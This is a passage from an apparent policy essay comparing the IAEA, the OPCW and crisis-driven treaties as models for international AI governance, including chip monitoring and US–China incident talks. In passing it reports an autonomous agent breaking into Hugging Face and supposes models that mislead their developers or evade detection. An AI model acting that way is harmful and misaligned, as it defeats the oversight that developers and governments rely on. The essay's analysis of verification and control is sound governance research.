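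The board has 35 member countries. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms, with attention to regional balance. No country has a veto on the board, but the agency cannot punish anyone. The Security Council decides on sanctions or military action, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each block a decision there.

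### From the Baruch Plan to the protocol of 1997

The first plan for an atomic agency was far more ambitious than the IAEA. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Security Council never adopted it. Studies in Hatz's review attribute the plan's failure to Soviet suspicion of American motives, the beginning of the Cold War, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and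 American domestic politics.

In December 1953, President Eisenhower made a smaller proposal, that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an agency that would distribute it for peaceful uses. The Soviet Union again asked for a ban on nuclear weapons first, but later joined the negotiations, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Its main task was to promote nuclear power. It could inspect only what it had supplied or what governments chose to place under its control, and its first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. It never became an important supplier of uranium, because exporting countries preferred to sell directly.

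The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave the agency much more to inspect. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and did not have to accept inspections, although all five later volunteered some civilian plants for inspection. According to one study in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

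West Germany and Japan worried that foreign inspectors would learn their industrial secrets, so the 1971 inspection rules limited routine visits to agreed points within declared plants. Iraq, which had joined the NPT, exploited that limit. Inspectors visited its declared reactors about twice a year and reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly in buildings at a research center they had been visiting for years.

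The agency's members responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must also declare activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces to check for traces of enriched uranium. The country may cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect unrelated secrets. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so the countries that worry inspectors most can decline it.

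Even a stronger agency depends on tips. Inspectors examined Iran's secret nuclear sites and found violations only after an Iranian opposition group exposed the sites in 2002. In 2006 the board referred Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Those sanctions helped lead to the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States later left. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. The agency therefore cannot control whether a finding by neutral inspectors contributes to a settlement or is followed by a war.

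### The chemical weapons inspectors

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons for everyone. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stockpiles. The convention created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997 and now covers 193 countries.

Its routine inspectors watched members destroy their declared weapons, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline. The inspectors also check that private chemical plants are not making weapons, visiting about 240 a year of the roughly 5,000 that qualify for inspection. Chemical companies helped draft the rules, partly to protect their trade secrets.

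The convention also allows challenge inspections. Any member can demand a search of any place in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. The accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might have to reveal how it had learned about the site. The accused country could also delay full access for up to five days, long enough to move a small laboratory. The United States weakened challenge inspections further with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse one on national security grounds.

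Britain had an obvious opportunity to ask the OPCW to search a Russian laboratory in 2018, when it accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent. It instead asked the inspectors to identify the poison, which they did. A month later, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had tried to hack the agency from a car parked next to its headquarters. An AI agency that knew where the leading laboratories were weakest would attract many more such attempts.

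Syria joined the convention in 2013 because the United States was threatening to strike it over a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had taken them away by the following summer. But the government had kept some weapons and used sarin again in 2017. Russia then vetoed a renewal of the UN-backed team that had been identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks. In 2018 a majority of the convention's members voted to let the OPCW assign blame itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Inspectors got wider access only after the government fell in December 2024.

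| Power | What governments have done with it |
|---|---|
| Routine inspections | Both agencies carry them out all year |
| Short-notice visits under the 1997 nuclear protocol | Regular, in countries that have accepted the protocol |
| Special nuclear inspection of a suspicious place | Romania invited one in 1992; North Korea refused one in 1993; none since |
| Referral to the Security Council | Sanctions on Iran; none on North Korea until 2006, 13 years after its first referral; no action on Syria's secret reactor |
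| Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | Never requested |
| Suspension of a member's rights at the OPCW | Syria, 2021 |

Governments readily use powers that treat all members alike but hesitate to use those that single out a suspect. If an AI agreement relied on surprise searches of suspicious data centers, those searches might therefore never happen. Frequent visits to randomly chosen sites would be safer to rely on, because nobody has to accuse anyone to start them.

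### The two kinds of body compared

| | Inspection agency | Standards body |
|---|---|---|
| What governments must agree first | What is forbidden or limited, and who must open up | That common rules are useful; details can follow |
| Access to secrets | Inspectors enter sensitive sites, under rules on where they may go and what they may measure | Auditors mostly look at laws, records and the work of national regulators |
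| Cost and staff | IAEA: over €400 million a year and about 2,500 staff, with more than a third of the money for inspections. OPCW: about €80 million and 500 staff | ICAO: over C$100 million a year and several hundred staff. Governments and companies pay for most of the checking |
| Speed of revision | Six years from the discoveries in Iraq to the 1997 protocol, then country by country | About two years for an aviation standard |
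| Who can block a decision | Nobody alone on the IAEA's board, but any of five countries in the Security Council | Nobody alone, though each country can opt out of a standard by giving notice |
| What happens after a violation | A report, and then whatever other governments decide to do | Other countries can close their markets |

Governments could afford an AI inspectorate. The IAEA's annual budget is small compared with the cost of one large AI data center. Hiring inspectors would be harder than funding them, because people who can tell what a cluster of chips is doing can earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

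An inspectorate can also revise its rules faster than the 1997 protocol suggests. In November 2019, 20 months after the Salisbury attack, the OPCW's members added the type of nerve agent used there to the convention's list of controlled chemicals. The list is in an annex, which members can change without a new treaty. An AI agreement could put its thresholds for computing power in a similar annex. But 20 months is a long time in AI, and the members would have to trust one another not to rewrite the annex to their own advantage.

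The IAEA also sets standards. It publishes rules for operating reactors safely, but most countries are not legally bound by them, and its experts review a reactor's safety only when the government invites them. A separate convention on nuclear safety, signed in 1994, relies on national reports that other members question at meetings. Governments gave inspectors powers to catch a country making bombs, but not to prevent a reactor accident like Chernobyl. Some of the gravest dangers from frontier AI, including a company losing control of a model, look more like an accident at a badly run plant than a secret weapons program. For those dangers, the nuclear precedent is closer to the aviation one than advocates of an "IAEA for AI" usually acknowledge.

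### An AI agency on the nuclear model

OpenAI's leaders suggested an international agency like the IAEA for superintelligence in 2023. Belfield gives a more detailed plan for an International AI Agency, which would both spread the benefits of AI and check compliance with safety rules. It would develop in five phases:

1. Governments evaluate the most capable models.
2. They build up the network of AI safety institutes.
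3. They agree on safeguards at international AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance with those safeguards.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centers.

Belfield's main reason is that frontier AI depends on large, visible and expensive facilities. An agency would have to watch only five to ten companies. By 2030, he writes, a single training run could use 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people.

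The plan starts with rules inside each country, such as a duty to tell the government about a planned training run. Belfield mentions a proposal to check for secret runs by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. A late answer would still need an explanation, because the chip might be busy with something harmless.

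Counting chips resembles accounting for plutonium. It is easier in one way, because chips come in whole units with serial numbers, while some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. Suppose a country declares a million advanced chips and the agency's records are wrong by 1 percent. Then 10,000 chips are unaccounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a data center becomes detectable from outside at about that size. Satellites and spies might find those chips if they were all in one place, but would probably miss them if they were split among ten sites. The agency would therefore have to keep its errors well below 1 percent. Chips are also harder to monitor in another way, because plutonium has few uses, whereas a chip at its declared location could be doing permitted or forbidden work.

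Hatz reports that most studies of the idea stress its limits, including the IAEA's weak record on enforcement. They also raise the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. The objection that private companies lead in AI is not very convincing, since the OPCW has inspected private chemical plants for decades. The difficulty of monitoring software is a stronger objection, which hardware inspections only partly address. Several scholars therefore expect overlapping institutions that draw on many models, with no single agency in charge.

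An even larger difficulty is that an agency for frontier AI would have to inspect the United States and China above all. The NPT exempts the countries that led in nuclear weapons, and the IAEA mainly inspects the rest. When the nuclear powers limited their weapons, in START I and other treaties, they inspected each other rather than let an international agency do it. The IAEA's last step, referral to the Security Council, would also fail, since the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. The OPCW is a better precedent, because its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their chemical weapons, though both had already decided they could do without them.

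### Trading access for restraint

Some proposals copy the NPT's bargain more than the IAEA's inspections. Hatz describes "NPT+", a plan by Emery-Xu and colleagues that is meant to need less intrusive monitoring. A limited number of countries would have advanced AI, all would follow rules on its use, and those without it would share the benefits. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's program, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and restrict supplies of chips and other essentials to countries that don't take part. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the safety rules of the AI agency he proposes in a similar way.

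Developing countries could object that such a club makes inequality permanent, as they do about the NPT. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The NPT's five nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament, so some countries would doubt a similar promise about AI. The bargain also requires the club to offer something others can't get elsewhere, which in 1968 was reactor technology. Today anyone can download capable Chinese models for free, so a country would gain much less by giving up its own ambitions. Access to large numbers of advanced chips might still be valuable enough to persuade countries to join.

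Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would rely less on inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set amount of computing power, using limits built into the chips, a worldwide registry of chips, and controls on exports and production. It compares the two approaches to ways of collecting tax, where an employer can withhold tax before paying a worker or the government can audit the worker later. The IAEA works like the auditor, while the proposed system would mostly prevent violations in advance. For instance, a chip might stop working unless its owner obtained a new license.

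That would remove the need to accuse anyone and wait for the Security Council to act. It also answers the objection that compute limits go out of date, because an expert panel could lower the threshold whenever a new model matched an older one with less computing power. But the proposal replaces the problem of how to punish violations with the problem of who controls the chips. Neither China nor the United States is likely to install chips that an official from the other country could switch off. Licenses that needed both governments' approval would give each a veto over the other's AI industry. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that the technology or the political will is ready, and they want governments to start developing both.

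Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries, as the aviation system does, falls between an inspection agency and a standards body. Because its auditors would not enter the laboratories, a country whose regulator helped hide a project could pass every audit, much as Iraq passed its routine nuclear inspections.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has created an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on July 16, 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Brazil and Ethiopia also joined, and the organization operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global,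 2026). The United States is not a member.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it and that 38 countries had become founding members. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, he also said China would keep working to bring the organization into operation, focusing on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

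WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, and none of its reported functions involves inspectors. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities: helping countries build AI skills, matching AI suppliers with countries that want AI, and supporting the UN's work. RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, also lists harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

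A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, cited the IAEA as a precedent and argued that WAICO should be able to harmonize safety standards and monitor members' compliance, because national regulation is not enough for AI, just as it was not enough for nuclear technology. But most of WAICO's members have no frontier developers, so even a strong inspectorate would find little to inspect outside China.

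China presents the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a remedy for unequal access to AI. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 calls it part of a strategy to build institutions under Beijing's leadership. He thinks it will make state control of information seem normal, even if it never replaces existing forums. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS believes WAICO mostly repackages projects that China already runs with individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding. She expects Chinese rules to spread more through Chinese models and equipment than through documents.

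Blablová also sees a possible benefit in WAICO, which would make many people safer if it encouraged stricter testing. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behavior than comparable Western ones, and developing countries increasingly use Chinese models because they are cheap. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's members will have a real choice of standards or adopt China's in practice. China's announcements so far don't settle that question, since WAICO has barely begun work.

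### Whether an agency can come before the bargain

Agencies with strong inspection powers have usually followed a political bargain. The OPCW came after the two largest owners of chemical weapons had decided to destroy most of their stocks. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants, several years after civilian governments had replaced military rule in both countries and the two presidents had begun visiting each other's once-secret facilities. The Baruch Plan was an attempt to create the bargain and the agency at the same time, and it produced neither.

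The IAEA seems to contradict this pattern because it opened eleven years before governments signed the NPT, but its strongest powers came later. Its founders had agreed on a smaller bargain, in which countries received help with nuclear power and accepted inspection of the material and equipment they were given. Inspectors could not demand access to all of a country's nuclear material until the NPT required its members to allow it. They could not look much beyond declared material until the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program persuaded governments to agree to more.

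The early agency's role in producing the NPT is harder to judge. The superpowers had other reasons to want the treaty, including China's first nuclear test in 1964 and Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. But by 1968 the IAEA had staff, inspection rules for reactors, and members from both sides of the Cold War, so negotiators could assign the treaty's inspections to it. Inspection was still difficult to negotiate, because several West European countries wanted to keep relying on their own regional inspectors. Without an existing agency, negotiators would also have had to design one, and the treaty might have taken longer or included weaker checks. This one case is evidence, at most, that an early agency can make a bargain easier to carry out once governments want it.

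Because it started early, Eisenhower's program also spread nuclear knowledge before strong controls existed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States, and the IAEA had no right to inspect it. An AI agency that began by distributing models could do more lasting harm, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. It would be safer to begin with work that a later limit on AI would need anyway, such as comparing tests, keeping a registry of chips and training inspectors.

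An early AI agency would also need both the United States and China as members. Both superpowers belonged to the IAEA from the beginning, so neither had to join a rival's organization in 1968. The network of AI institutes has no Chinese member, and WAICO has no American one. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, one of them would have to join an organization the other had helped build before either body could take on the inspections.

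## Crises and near-misses as triggers of agreements

A strong AI agency would need a bargain between the United States and China, and many people think only a disaster would produce one. In Chesterman's strong version of this view, "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis." His examples include the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the IAEA, which he traces to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

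A weaker claim is that crises speed up agreements that somebody has already prepared. One major institution founded in calm times would refute the strong claim that crises are necessary, but a crisis that led to nothing would not, because a crisis could be necessary without being sufficient. The weaker claim holds only if a draft or set of rules existed before the crisis and governments moved faster afterward.

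### From event to text

The *Titanic* sank on April 15, 1912, killing about 1,500 people. It carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, which was legal because the British rules dated from 1894, when ships were much smaller. The British inquiry reported in July 1912 and recommended an international conference. Thirteen countries met in London in November 1913 and signed the first convention on safety of life at sea on January 20, 1914. They had no general safety treaty to build on, but an 1889 conference had agreed on rules to prevent collisions, and a 1906 convention covered ships' radios. The First World War kept the new convention from taking effect as planned, and governments replaced it in 1929.

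During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The United States had already suggested better emergency communications that April, as part of a disarmament plan. It proposed a direct line in December, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on June 20, 1963.

The other agreement of 1963, a partial ban on nuclear tests, grew out of talks that began in 1958. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed banning all tests except those underground, which would require no inspectors, but the Soviet Union rejected the draft. After the crisis the governments first tried for a complete ban but could not agree on inspections. The United States asked for seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They returned to the partial ban, finished the text in ten days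 in July 1963, and signed it on August 5. Public fear of radioactive fallout had been growing since the 1950s, so the crisis was only one of the pressures on the governments.

India tested a nuclear device on May 18, 1974. A committee of exporting countries had been working since 1971 on a list of goods that should not be sold without IAEA inspection, and it published the list that September. But France, a major exporter, did not belong to the committee. Seven exporters, including France, began meeting in London in 1975. West Germany's agreement to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology alarmed the United States and gave the group another reason to finish its guidelines, which it agreed on in September 1977.

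The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. Two days later workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation, and that evening the Soviet government admitted the accident. Experts met in Vienna from July 21 to August 15 and drafted two conventions, one on notifying other countries and one on sending help. Governments adopted both on September 26. The experts could work quickly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

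These histories fit the weaker claim fairly well. The Chernobyl negotiators had the most complete text to start from and finished in five months, while the nuclear exporters took 40 months. But the Chernobyl negotiators also had an easier task, since governments give up much less by promising to report accidents than by forgoing profitable sales.

### Crises that led to little, and agreements without one

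The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had led to only a modest international result, the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the convention on nuclear safety to require countries to improve older reactors. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, and in 2015 members settled for a legally non-binding declaration. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count, but WHO's members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left its most disputed part, the sharing of virus samples and vaccines, for later. Chesterman himself cites climate change as a crisis with fairly clear science and too little action.

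Even the atomic bomb did not produce international control of atomic energy. A study of the years from 1943 to 1951, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, finds that a spectacular new technology and a sense of crisis can make governments take up proposals that would normally seem naive. The 1946 American idea of an international authority over the world's uranium won over even some skeptics, but the study describes such support as "tenuous and fleeting" and finds that secrecy and muddled policymaking helped undermine it.

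Governments have also made agreements without a crisis. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 grew out of joint research, and the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit came before anyone had put one there. States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. In another excerpt in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection, Scharre explains that an early ban can be easier because armies don't yet own the weapon and are unsure how useful it will be. But they may underestimate how terrible it is until they see it in battle.

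These treaties do not clearly refute Chesterman, because he is writing about major institutions. The World Trade Organization is a better test. It opened in 1995 after eight years of trade talks, and no war or economic collapse forced governments to create it. The end of the Cold War could be counted as a crisis, but a definition that broad would make Chesterman's claim less informative. So would allowing a gap as long as the twelve years between Hiroshima and the opening of the IAEA, because few twentieth-century institutions opened without a major crisis in the preceding twelve years.

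### Why a list of successes misleads

Tracing famous treaties back to their origins usually turns up a disaster, but this method misses the disasters that led to no agreement. The excursion steamer *General Slocum* burned in New York in 1904, killing about 1,000 people, and no international conference followed. Few people outside New York remember it, whereas histories of safety at sea routinely cover the *Titanic*.

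Suppose historians follow 20 dangerous technologies for 50 years each, for a total of 1,000 years of observation. They find 20 agreements, 12 of them within two years of a crisis. How strongly this evidence links agreements to crises depends on how common crises were.

| | If crises were rare | If crises were common |
|---|---|---|
| Years within two years of a crisis | 200 | 600 |
| Agreements in those years | 12, or 6% a year | 12, or 2% a year |
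| All other years | 800 | 400 |
| Agreements in those years | 8, or 1% a year | 8, or 2% a year |

Sixty percent of the agreements followed a crisis, but whether crises made agreements more likely depends on how common crises were. Agreements were six times as likely after a crisis as at other times if crises were rare, but no more likely if crises were common.

A fair count would therefore have to define a crisis before looking at what followed, for instance by the number of deaths, and use the same time limit for every case. It would have to include crises that led to no agreement and near-misses that became public only decades later. To test the weaker claim, historians would also need to record what drafts existed before each crisis, and compare drafts that were followed by a crisis with drafts that were not. They should also record how much each agreement constrained states, since otherwise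 a hotline would count as much as the abolition of a class of missiles.

### Agreements fitted to the last accident

A public accident shows everyone which precaution was missing. Governments can agree on that precaution quickly without settling their larger disputes, so the resulting agreement tends to be narrow.

| Crisis | Time to agreement | What the text dealt with | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
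| *Titanic* | 21 months | Lifeboats, radio watches, icebergs, and the construction of passenger ships | Most cargo ships |
| Cuba | 8 months for the hotline, 9 for the test ban | Slow messages; tests in the air, in space and under water | The missiles, and underground tests |
| India's test | 40 months | Exports of nuclear material and plants | India's own program, and most dual-use goods until 1992 |
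| Chernobyl | 5 months | Warning other countries and helping them | The safety of reactors, until a separate convention in 1994 |

The 1914 convention was the broadest of these agreements, perhaps because the inquiries had found so many problems and safety at sea was not a matter of military rivalry among shipping countries.

A rule written in response to one accident can contribute to another. After the *Titanic* sank, American reformers won a law requiring more lifeboats. In July 1915 the owners of the *Eastland*, an already unstable Great Lakes steamer, added boats and rafts to its upper decks. Three weeks later it rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing more than 800 people. The extra weight was one of several causes.

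An AI agreement written after a break-in could have a similar gap. It might require companies to isolate the computers on which they test models' hacking skills, but do nothing about a model that misleads its developers during ordinary use.

### Near-misses that stay secret

The response to the downing of a Korean airliner in 1983 shows how much publicity can matter. On September 1 of that year, a Soviet fighter shot down the airliner after it strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. By the following May, ICAO's members had agreed to amend the aviation convention to forbid the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

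The other event was the false alarm of September 26, when Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. It could have led to far more deaths than the destruction of the airliner did. But the Soviet military kept it secret, so it couldn't alarm the public and diplomats couldn't use it as an argument. The story came out in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The comparison is imperfect, since only one of the two events killed anybody. Publicity is also not enough to produce an agreement. In November 1979, an American warning center mistook training data for a Soviet attack, and newspapers reported it within days. The Senate investigated, and the military built a separate site for testing its software, but the United States and the Soviet Union made no new agreement about false alarms.

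Companies can hide AI near-misses in the same way. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In this case, a victim outside the company could raise the alarm.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 led to the US–China channel

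The two governments were already discussing AI before the break-in. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda of Trump's visit to Beijing, noting that new models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Lawder (2026) reported on May 14, during the visit, that the delegations were working on a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting such models. At the end of the month US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the two sides had agreed in Beijing to keep talking about guardrails (Mitchell, 2026).

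On July 21, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, *Exclusive-US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026) cited five people who knew of plans for the September talks. It called the talks an outcome of the May summit. According to Asia Times (2026), Trump confirmed the talks two days later and said he and Xi had discussed the subject in Beijing, so the break-in did not start the process.

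Accounts differ on how firm the plan was in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) says the leaders agreed then to launch talks, while Lim and Kok say they discussed a dialogue without formalizing it. If nothing was settled in May, the summer's incidents could have done more to bring about the talks.

These incidents may have changed what the talks were about. The May protocol concerned people misusing AI, whereas the September channel covers incidents of any origin. Shortly before the September talks, Reuters reported that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent later said the talks had covered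 uncontrolled AI agents. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description well.

However, officials did not give the break-in as their reason. In a statement on September 16, Bessent spoke of "avoiding shared risks" and of keeping the two countries' systems from splitting apart (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). When he announced the proposal four days later, he spoke of "common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The official Chinese notice mentions no incident either (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). In his November speech, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews.com).

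Bessent named a different incident in his interview with Brown. He said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped persuade Beijing of the technology's power. His choice is weak evidence of the American side's motives, because an American negotiator has an obvious reason to mention a Chinese model's failure and leave out an American model's.

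The incidents may also have led to the channel through public pressure. Lim and Kok write that calls for common standards grew more urgent after the break-in. In the week of the summit, OpenAI asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). ABC News thinks such remarks helped create the conditions for the channel. But experts had proposed agreements on AI incidents for years, so negotiators could have thought of one without the break-in.

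The incidents probably influenced a negotiation already under way, as the weaker claim would predict, but it is unclear how much. An American proposal from June or early July would help settle that question. If it already contained an alert system, the break-in at most sped things up. Worry about what new models could do seems to have put AI on the agenda in May, and governments can have that worry before anything goes wrong.

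The channel doesn't test the strong claim, because a one-sentence promise to set up a line of communication is not a major institution. The incidents also did not lead Trump to accept deeper limits, and he still rejected global rules in November.

### Preparing texts in advance

If crises help most when a text is ready, governments and scholars should write the texts now. The draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues is an attempt at such a text for the most ambitious kind of limit. Governments could also prepare smaller texts. An annex to the US–China channel could list the incidents that require an alert, name the officials on call, and oblige both sides to meet within a few days of a serious incident. The two governments could also draft a temporary limit on training that would start only if both agreed, and test before a crisis how they would verify compliance.

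Drafting agreements before a crisis has drawbacks. A draft addresses the accident its writers expect, which may not be the one that happens. Chinese officials could see a text written only by Americans as a plan to lock in an American lead, so unofficial groups with Chinese and American members might be better suited to write the drafts. And in an emergency, governments may adopt a bad draft because it is the only one available and nobody has time to write another.

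Governments reached agreement within five months of Chernobyl, which was fast for diplomacy, but AI companies can release several new models in that time. Chesterman calls AI "a fast-moving challenge with no consensus", and a crisis might not create a consensus if the two governments disagreed about its cause.

### If the first crisis is beyond repair

Waiting for a crisis makes sense only if governments can still respond after the first serious one. Suppose that each year brings a 20 percent chance of an AI accident bad enough to alarm governments without crippling them, and a 2 percent chance of one beyond repair. The odds are then ten to one that the alarming accident comes first. If both chances were 20 percent, either accident would be equally likely to come first. Even at ten-to-one odds, if only a quarter of alarming accidents led to an adequate limit, there would be less than a one-in-four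 chance that the first alarming accident came before an irreparable one and led to such a limit.

Nobody knows the chances, and they probably change together as models become more capable. Smaller accidents may also be a poor guide to the worst one. A model that hacks a company's computers leaves traces that investigators can find, but a more capable model might avoid detection until it was too late to stop it.

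People who doubt that this kind of disaster is possible can reasonably expect AI governance to develop as shipping and aviation rules did, through fixes made after accidents. Those who take the possibility seriously need states to accept major restrictions before the crisis, but the arms agreements reached in calm times, such as those on Antarctica and blinding lasers, mostly required their members to give up little.

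## Whether modest agreements lead to ambitious ones

People who favor starting small often argue that small agreements lead to more ambitious ones. Their main example is the series of nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which began with a hotline and eventually let each side's inspectors count the warheads on the other's missiles.

| Signed | Agreement | What the superpowers accepted | What became of it |
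|---|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Hotline | A direct line between capitals | Still exists |
| August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Still in force |
| May 1972 | SALT I and the ABM Treaty | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles; two missile defense sites each | SALT I expired in 1977; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| July 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | No underground tests above 150 kilotons | In force since 1990 |
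| December 1987 | INF Treaty | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | The United States left in 2019, after Russia deployed a banned missile |
| July 1991 | START I | 6,000 counted warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired in 2009 |
| September 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | No nuclear test explosions anywhere | Never took effect |

The obligations mostly grew heavier over time, but that does not show that each agreement led to the next. Some other factor could have caused the increase.

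People's views of partial agreements depend partly on why they want arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims. People who want disarmament tend to accept a limited treaty as progress toward a larger one. Those who want a stable military balance are more skeptical, because a partial treaty leaves part of the technical problem unsolved. Those who want an advantage over a dangerous rival judge each agreement by whether it helps their side. An incident channel for AI could satisfy all three groups, but they would then disagree about what should follow.

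### The ban that left testing underground

The Limited Test Ban Treaty covered only nuclear explosions that other countries could detect from a distance. A bomb that explodes in the air produces a flash, a pressure wave, and radioactive dust that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometers away. The United States launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear tests in space in October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect.

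The only sign of an underground nuclear test might be a tremor. In 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva and proposed a network of about 170 land stations to distinguish these tests from earthquakes. Within months, new American measurements suggested that the network would leave many more tremors unexplained than the experts had thought. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large cavern would shake the ground far less than one packed in rock. Inspectors could have visited the sites of unexplained tremors, but the two governments never agreed on how many visits to allow.

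Fallout declined quickly. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that it exposed the average person to 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, the peak year, or about 5 percent of the natural background dose. By the early 2000s the annual dose was 0.005 millisieverts. The treaty explains only part of this decline, since both superpowers had finished their last series of atmospheric tests by the end of 1962 and fallout would have begun to decline anyway. The treaty helped by keeping them from starting another series. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

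The superpowers continued testing underground after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and each set off roughly twice as many nuclear explosions after it as before. President Kennedy had promised his military chiefs an extensive underground program to win their support for the treaty. Those tests helped American designers develop warheads small enough for one missile to carry several, and SALT I then set no limit on those warheads.

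The partial ban may have made a full one harder to get. Parents had worried about radioactive strontium in their children's milk, and after 1963 they had less reason to. The historian Paul Boyer reports that 64 percent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did by the mid-1960s. The end of the crises over Berlin and Cuba could also explain much of that change. The comprehensive ban came 33 years after the partial one, although the 1963 treaty had named an end to all tests as its goal.

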